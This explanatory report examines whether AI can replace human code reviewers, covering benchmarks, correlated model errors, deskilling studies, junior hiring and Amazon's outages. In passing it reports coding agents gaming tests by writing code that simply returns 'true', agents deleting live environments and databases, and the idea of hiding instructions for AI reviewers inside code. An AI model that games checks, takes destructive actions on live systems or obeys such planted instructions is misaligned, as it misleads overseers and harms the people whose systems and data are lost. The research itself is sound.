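*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a team at StrongDM, a security software company, checks code written by AI agents under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents cheated by writing code that simply returned "true". It now writes "scenarios" that describe what a user should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that agents can't rewrite them to suit the code. An AI judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy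 the user. The team also built copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. McCarthy reports no defect rates, so the account doesn't show how well the method works.

People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do and correct problems in the system as a whole. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this approach upends how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

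*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI made human review optional. Three engineers, later seven, used the company's Codex agent to build an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months. Agents reviewed nearly all of the roughly 1,500 pull requests. The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. They also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI code until they automated much of that work.

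Lopopolo warns against assuming that other projects could do the same without a similar investment. The team started with an empty codebase and recorded its decisions where agents could find them, so it had no decades-old system whose history only a few employees knew. It also accepted changes with few checks because mistakes were easy to correct. That is reasonable for an internal tool with several hundred users, but a bank can't always reverse a wrong payment.

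Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses AI review on a much larger scale but keeps human reviewers. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers check a change in areas such as security and performance, and another agent combines their findings. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes in 30 days. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. Cloudflare says the system is not yet a replacement for human review, because it often lacks information about why something was designed the way it was and can't confirm that every other program affected by a change still works.

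None of these accounts describes a company that dismissed its reviewers and then measured what happened.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The best evidence on performance comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of the cases a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half someone found it only afterwards. AI reviewers then examined each original change without being told that it contained a bug.

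The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The best result from a model available in February 2026 was 47.7%. The rate rose by 24 percentage points in about five months, so figures from July may already understate what AI can do.

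*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate, with the best systems finding only about a third of known defects. But these systems used older or smaller models and simpler set-ups, in which the AI reviewed a change in one pass or criticised and revised its own review. The gap between the two results suggests that a firm can't assume a product sold as an AI reviewer will perform as well as the best one.

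Performance fell by up to 25.5% when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company. In the open-source projects, a reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs from the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. The rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaved when it ran. The company's larger share of these harder-to-see bugs explained only about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models had been trained on some of the open-source code but could not have been trained on the private code.

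Across six leading models, AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code, and they did worse on larger changes, which is a disadvantage when coding agents make pull requests larger.

Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while AI was better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that firms can do without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that a person should remain responsible for the final decision on anything more important. *The End of Code Review* makes a similar exception for risky changes, though the threshold would differ between the two papers.

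### False alarms and ignored comments

An AI could find most bugs and still be a poor replacement if it buried them in false alarms. The test by Yang and colleagues doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the test checked only whether any of them identified one known bug. The rest might have pointed out real problems, reflected matters of taste or been wrong.

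Pereira and colleagues did judge whether the other comments were useful. They rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by whether its advice seemed sensible would have greatly overestimated how many of the defects it caught.

In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for changes suggested by people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but too minor to bother with. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time.

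Cloudflare's engineers overrode the AI on only 0.6% of changes, but this rate can understate false alarms. The system leans towards approval and blocks a merge only for serious problems, so engineers had no need to override a mistaken comment that didn't block them.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

*The End of Code Review* admits that an AI may silently approve a change when an unsure person would have spoken up. If that happens, nobody knows to send the change to a person. The paper's main remedy is to have several agents, perhaps running different models, review each change and to require them to agree. How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss different errors.

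Suppose one reviewer misses a share m₁ of defects and another misses m₂. The correlation r measures how far they miss the same ones. It is 0 if their misses are independent and, when both miss equally often, 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss a defect is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each reviewer misses 20% of defects, the first term is 4% and the square root is 16%. The table shows how many of 1,000 defects both would miss.

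| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss | Defects missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 152 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

One reviewer lets 200 defects through. A second reviewer would catch 160 of those if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only 80 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

AI models tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

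These figures probably overstate the problem for code review. A surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong at once, but a reviewer is looking for a bug that is already in the code. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models seem to agree too much depends on what they are compared with. Two models may fail on the same question because they share a flaw or because the question is hard.

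Models also make the same specific mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, so a second AI reviewer may add less when both models are better.

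Evidence from programming is more encouraging. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch decision program from a 1986 experiment with human programmers, then ran each version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Yet taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Several agents can therefore help even when their errors overlap, which gives some support to Monperrus's proposal in *The End of Code Review*, although the agents in this experiment wrote code rather than reviewing it.

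Song tested AI reviewers directly on 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written, with 150 errors planted in them. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also reports gaps in some of the records.

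In the tests by Yang and colleagues, combining three reviews by the same OpenAI model raised the share of bugs found by about 3.5 percentage points, while using three different models raised it by 2.5 points. Another agent merged the findings into one ranked list and may have dropped some correct ones, so this isn't a clean test of how independent the reviews were. Still, a firm would have paid more than three times the price of a single review for a fairly small gain.

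Even an AI reviewing its own code can catch many of the errors. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical solver had proved insecure and asked each model to look for security flaws in its own work. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%). But the request specified what kind of problem to look for, and the test included no safe code, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

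A misleading description can also lead every AI reviewer to miss the same error. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the pull request and a code comment both described what a line was supposed to do, but the line did something else. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved it. An attacker could exploit this weakness by hiding instructions for the AI reviewer in the code.

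### What a person adds to an AI reviewer

The same benchmark roughly shows how often people and AI miss the same bugs. By design, people had missed 50% of the bugs in it. Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%, and both missed 17.9%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 14%, so the correlation between them is about 0.17. That is low, but the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody ever found.

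In the earlier example, an overloaded team catches 40% of 150 defects and misses 90. The table shows what happens if the firm uses AI instead of the team or alongside it, assuming a correlation of 0.17. The 72% rate is roughly what Claude Opus 5 achieved on open-source code, and 50% is an illustrative rate for private code.

| Share of defects AI catches | Missed by AI alone | Missed by AI and people together | Extra defects people catch |
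|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| 50% | 75 | 51 | 24 |

In both cases, AI alone misses fewer defects than the overloaded team did, so a firm that replaced the team with a good AI reviewer might improve its checking. Keeping the team alongside the AI would be better still, and people add about twice as much when the AI is weaker.

### Has AI review made it easier to keep up?

Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. If AI could take over much of the reviewing, they should have found their workload easier to manage. Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made it worse, and 68% said it had made them faster.

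These answers don't show that AI review fails to reduce the workload. Developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it, and one said that was why they had built a review agent. Nearly everyone in the survey had some experience of AI review, leaving few people without any for comparison. Most respondents also used AI to assist them. Of those asked how they used it, 79% had it help them understand a change, but only 23% let it post comments automatically. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens when AI replaces a reviewer.

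Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

Some open-source projects have returned to human review after initially trusting agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written code. The company that He and colleagues studied moved towards less human review over a similar period, so AI review hasn't had the same effect everywhere.

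### When a computer can check every step

In mathematics, machine checking can already replace human readers for most of a proof. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Nobody has to read even a long proof line by line to know that its steps are valid.

Unlike an AI reviewer, Lean accepts a proof step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, however convincing it looks. Errors by the AI that wrote the proof therefore can't get through, and nobody has to ask whether a second AI would miss them too.

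People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. A flawless proof of a slightly different claim would not settle the original question. These checks are manageable when the statement is short and mathematicians already agree on what it should mean. They can examine it closely and leave the steps of the proof to the computer.

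Programmers can use the same approach, called formal verification, to prove that a program meets a precise specification. It works well for general requirements, such as never reading outside the program's permitted memory. But most business software has no complete specification. In the payments example, an engineer might specify that the program must round every fee to the nearest cent. A fee of €2.346 would become €2.35, and a computer could prove that the code always follows the rule. If the partner bank requires fees to be rounded down, the correct fee is €2.34, so the customer's bill would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

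Writing a better specification is difficult. Ron and colleagues used a missile-launch program with a detailed specification that researchers had known since the 1980s, yet many of the failures that the AI-written versions shared came from difficult or ambiguous parts of it. More AI reviewers working from the same document might misunderstand it in the same way.

Firms may not be able to write complete rules for insurance claims, hiring or customer complaints, because staff often work out the right decision only when an unusual case arises. AI can still review this work, but someone has to supply missing rules or clarify vague ones. A firm could therefore more safely replace a reviewer who mainly looked for ordinary coding errors than an engineer who knew what a partner bank had agreed to.

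## Does working with AI wear down the skills oversight needs?

Even a firm that keeps its best reviewers needs them to stay skilled, and will eventually need successors. AI could interfere with this in three ways. Experienced staff may lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling. Juniors may complete tasks with AI without learning to judge the result. Firms may also stop hiring juniors, which would leave nobody in training.

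### Do experienced staff get worse?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648) within about three months. The 95% confidence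 interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The clinics also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. That could mean their skills had declined, or that a change in patients or workload affected examinations both with and without AI.

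Margondai and colleagues also report the objection that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for one measure, the average number of adenomas per examination, which still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

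A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
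|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain, because they might have improved over those two years anyway and a few of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up over three years.

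Most reviewers in firms are closer to the Polish doctors, because they use AI every day and must sometimes judge without its help. But spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow skill. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those abilities are more like the ones a code reviewer needs. For experienced programmers, Margondai and colleagues found only industry data and self-reports, which can't establish whether AI causes a loss of skill.

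### Do people learn less when AI helps?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for Anthropic with 52 programmers. All knew Python but had to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

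The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result isn't only about beginners but also about experienced engineers learning a new tool.

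Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it do all the work | 19.5 min | 39% |
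| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

The top three groups scored about as well as people without AI, or better. But each group averaged only about four people, and they chose their own approach. More curious programmers may both ask more questions and remember more, so telling everyone to ask questions might not raise their scores this much.

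The assistant in that trial answered questions in a chat window, whereas Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a coding agent that edits files directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web-based variation on noughts and crosses, either with the agent or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate code in less time but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. Students who pasted the task instructions into the agent or accepted its edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

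With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. A manager who judged the students by their code alone could not have told which of them were fit to review other people's code. The result also suggests one reason so many reviewers now meet authors who can't explain their changes. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a similar experiment with 55 students, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used AI.

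Other trials have found gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and that a smaller advantage remained after a week. Fan's review of such studies, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), notes that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had the AI generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

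The tool's design can matter as well as the user's habits. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary school maths students. Compared with a control group, students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, differences in students' motivation are unlikely to explain the results.

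Most of these experiments measured learning over an hour or a few weeks, while a reviewer's judgement develops over years. The longer studies are observational. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a mathematics platform and found that, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems AI could solve and remembered less when tested under supervision. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice habits suggested reliance on AI tended to progress more slowly, except among those who had reached elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI differently, or they may already have had the skills.

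Evidence on trainee doctors is thinner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but the study included only six people. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* found that none of the trials it covered tested trainees afterwards without AI.

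Fan concludes that AI's effect on people's unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on how much of the thinking they do themselves. No study yet shows whether AI is reducing skills across a whole profession.

### What juniors learn from colleagues

Juniors also learn from the people who review their work, but 62% of respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues said code review felt less like mentoring than before. Half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. One interviewee no longer felt like a mentor to other engineers because those engineers passed the review comments on to an AI: "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs."

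Some of this teaching may no longer be necessary. Of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 no longer ask senior colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to use, because AI answers such questions. They still ask about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. Seniors can therefore spend their time on what only they know, such as the partner bank's rounding rule.

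Juniors may not know which questions to ask. In the past, a junior who asked someone how to round a number might also have heard about the bank. Most interviewees also said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error, though some had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function they didn't understand.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

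*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which draws on payroll records from tens of thousands of firms up to 2025. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms had grown by 6% to 12%. The paper also cites two studies, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen and by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found that junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI.

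Economists dispute how much of this AI caused. The fall began in late 2022, before coding agents were in wide use, when technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring and borrowing had become more expensive. Those pressures could explain the fall even though the number of older developers grew. A firm in trouble might be expected to cut staff of all ages, but a hiring freeze for any reason would shrink the younger group and enlarge the older one. Suppose a firm has 40 developers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and 100 older ones. If it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves, ten of the younger developers turn 26, so the younger group shrinks by 25% and the older group grows by 10%.

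Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding is harder to explain this way because it concerns firms that adopted generative AI, whereas higher interest rates affected other firms too. But the early adopters may have been the firms that had hired too many people. Liu and Webber's Federal Reserve study of job advertisements can't settle the question because they did not look at juniors separately.

The cause matters for oversight mainly because it affects whether hiring will recover. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026) expects that it will. His 50-person consulting firm had never employed traditional software developers until AI made one productive enough to be worth the salary. It hired its first in January 2026 and a second in April. If many small firms do the same, total employment could end up above its earlier peak, though Collie expects it to fall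 first. His firm sells AI services, and he doesn't say whether the new developers were juniors. A company that wants one person to do the work of three may well prefer someone experienced, and a lone developer has no senior colleague to learn from.

### Why a shortage shows up late

A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but may not run short of experts for years. Suppose it has 40 senior engineers who can review difficult work and 24 juniors, who each need six years to reach that level. Each year four juniors become senior and four seniors (10%) leave, so the number of seniors stays at 40.

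If the firm then stops hiring juniors, nothing seems wrong for six years, because the juniors it already has replace the seniors who leave, but after that it has no juniors left to promote.

| Years after junior hiring stops | Senior engineers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 |
| 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 14 | 17 |

If the firm notices in year eight and starts hiring juniors again, the first of them will be ready in year 14, when only 17 of the seniors remain. It could hire experienced people instead, but that would be difficult if its competitors had also stopped training juniors. Laying off seniors would make the shortage start sooner.

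The firm may have even less warning if it keeps hiring juniors but they learn too little. Suppose only half of them reach the old standard. After five years, the firm would still list 40 senior engineers, but only about 32 could do the job properly. Rohde calls this "masking": AI output hides a firm's loss of abilities, and the firm may find out only when something breaks. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same problem on a small scale in an experiment with logic puzzles, where people later did worse without AI than their performance with it had suggested.

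A firm might reasonably accept this risk. AI reviewers have improved so much within months that nobody can say how many human experts a firm will need in six years. If it needs only 17, it will have saved the cost of training the rest, but if it needs 40, it won't be able to train them quickly.

### Are the skills themselves changing?

Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out each instruction for a particular type of processor. Most stopped when compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, became good enough. Few programmers today could check a compiler's output, and most people don't see that as a failure of oversight. On this view, reading code line by line may be the next skill that most programmers can safely lose.

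Evidence from earlier technologies gives this argument some support. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, about 37% described taking on work they couldn't have done before AI. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI and guiding it by writing down things they knew but had never recorded.

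Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they use AI they are less likely to step through code with a debugger, learn a new programming language or review other developers' pull requests. The paper suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant. But engineers may be reading less code because they trust AI too much or have too little time, and a survey of what they do can't show that they no longer need to read code.

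The comparison with assembly works best for details that machines handle reliably. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search. The comparison also works when people can check the result without reading the code, such as when a program ported to another language must behave exactly like the original.

The comparison with compilers works less well when the instructions are incomplete. A compiler uses fixed rules to translate a program that already specifies what the computer should do. A coding agent often starts with a few sentences and has to guess the rest, such as a partner bank's rounding rule, and someone must notice if it guesses wrong. Compilers also make so few mistakes that programmers can usually assume a fault lies in their own code, whereas developers still revert a noticeable share of agents'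 changes.

In *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (2026), engineers listed debugging, software architecture and checking AI output among the skills their work requires. One said that spotting made-up or outdated output takes a strong grasp of the programming language and the system's architecture. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, even when an agent had written it.

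*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also argues that juniors can't skip coding and learn to write specifications instead, because writing a precise specification requires a deep understanding of code and of how the system behaves. This is an argument rather than a finding, and none of these studies trained one group to write code and another only to specify and test it, then compared how many AI errors each caught.

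## Have job cuts already let AI errors through?

Job cuts let an AI error through if an AI contributed to the error and someone who lost their job would probably have caught it. The fact that an outage followed a layoff doesn't establish either condition. Amazon is the best-known possible case. It announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while pressing its engineers to use AI tools, and it had a series of outages that winter. The Financial Times linked some of them to AI, and Amazon published two rebuttals.

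### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power. According to GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent act without human intervention.

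Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said someone had set up the access controls wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times had also reported a second AWS disruption involving AI. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

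The two accounts of the December event conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change, and an agent can delete a live system only if it has permission to. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds, again from the newspaper's sources, that the tools had the same permissions as human staff but their output did not get the usual approval.

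Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That suggests a second opinion wasn't required in December, so the missing safeguard was probably a rule rather than a reviewer who had been laid off. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that the new rule depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. That is a fair worry about the new rule, but it doesn't explain what happened in December.

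A similar accident happened without any layoffs. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish.

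### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives reported losses of 6.3 million orders from that outage and 120,000 from one three days earlier.

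The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the incidents. Its reports and Amazon's replies conflict on three points.

| Subject | Financial Times report | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The role of AI | The note listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents" | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| New approval rules | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | Amazon introduced no such rule |
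| Job cuts | Engineers said the cuts had left them with more incidents to handle | The cuts did not cause an increase in outages |

Amazon and the newspaper were partly describing different things when they discussed AI's role. Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer then typed the change by hand, it was AI-assisted but contained no AI-written code. The company and the newspaper still disagree about how many incidents AI contributed to. According to Roytburg, someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistaken draft, and outsiders can't tell which without the full investigation reports.

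Amazon has denied making a special rule for junior engineers who use AI, but it seems to have added human checks to its most important systems. Internal documents described by Canadian Occupational Safety set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with extra approvals and more documentation required before a change could go live.

Some records already present the disputed account as fact. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. A researcher who counted such entries to measure the harm from AI would include these outages, even though Amazon denies the stated cause.

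### What the outdated wiki shows

Even by Amazon's account, outdated institutional knowledge from a wiki reached a live system through an AI, and Amazon's systems let one person's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so nobody can attribute the six-hour outage or its lost orders to the wiki.

Job cuts could have contributed if the person who used to update the page had left, or if the engineer had no experienced colleague to ask or too little time to ask one. But company wikis go out of date without layoffs too. Amazon could check who last maintained the page, whether that person had since left, and who would normally have reviewed the change.

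The evidence for layoffs as a cause comes mainly from current and former staff. A long-serving employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* said the workload felt "untenable" and that problems were piling up. *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that remaining staff have absorbed the work of those who left. According to a summary on daily.dev, James Gosling, creator of the Java programming language and a former AWS employee, said layoffs in teams critical to infrastructure contributed.

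These people are well placed to notice a heavier workload, but not to judge what would have happened without the layoffs. It is also unclear how many of the people who left had checked engineering work. Roytburg says the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. Gergely Orosz reports that software engineers made up 25% of the 2,300 people laid off in Washington State, or about 575. None of these sources identifies a reviewer whose absence let one of the March errors through.

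An Amazon engineer gave Nolan a different explanation: people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If so, errors could get through even without job cuts. Management pressure may have encouraged this, since TechRadar reports a target for 80% of developers to use AI at least once a week. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November, Amazon had revised its engineering guidelines to stress results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

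### How unusual was the week?

Quinn criticises Amazon's response harshly but doesn't think its outages were unusually frequent or severe, because every large company has bad weeks. Whether four severe incidents in a week need a special explanation depends on how many Amazon normally has. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of four or more in a given week is:

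P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

With an average of one incident a week, the chance in any given week is about 1.9%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 63%. With an average of one a month, such a week would occur in only about one year in 200. Amazon described the March incidents as separate and unrelated, which fits the formula's assumption of independence, but the company would have to publish its usual rate of incidents for anyone to use the formula.

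An earlier AWS failure, in October 2025, disrupted Fortnite, Reddit and many other services because of a fault in the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. PC Gamer notes that AI coding tools did not cause it. Amazon's October layoffs can't have caused it either, because the company announced them about a week later, though earlier rounds might have played a part.

### Firms that took people back

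A firm may reverse an AI-related job cut for reasons other than AI errors. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The problem on record was that the bank had misjudged how much work remained for people, not that wrong answers from the bot had gone uncaught.

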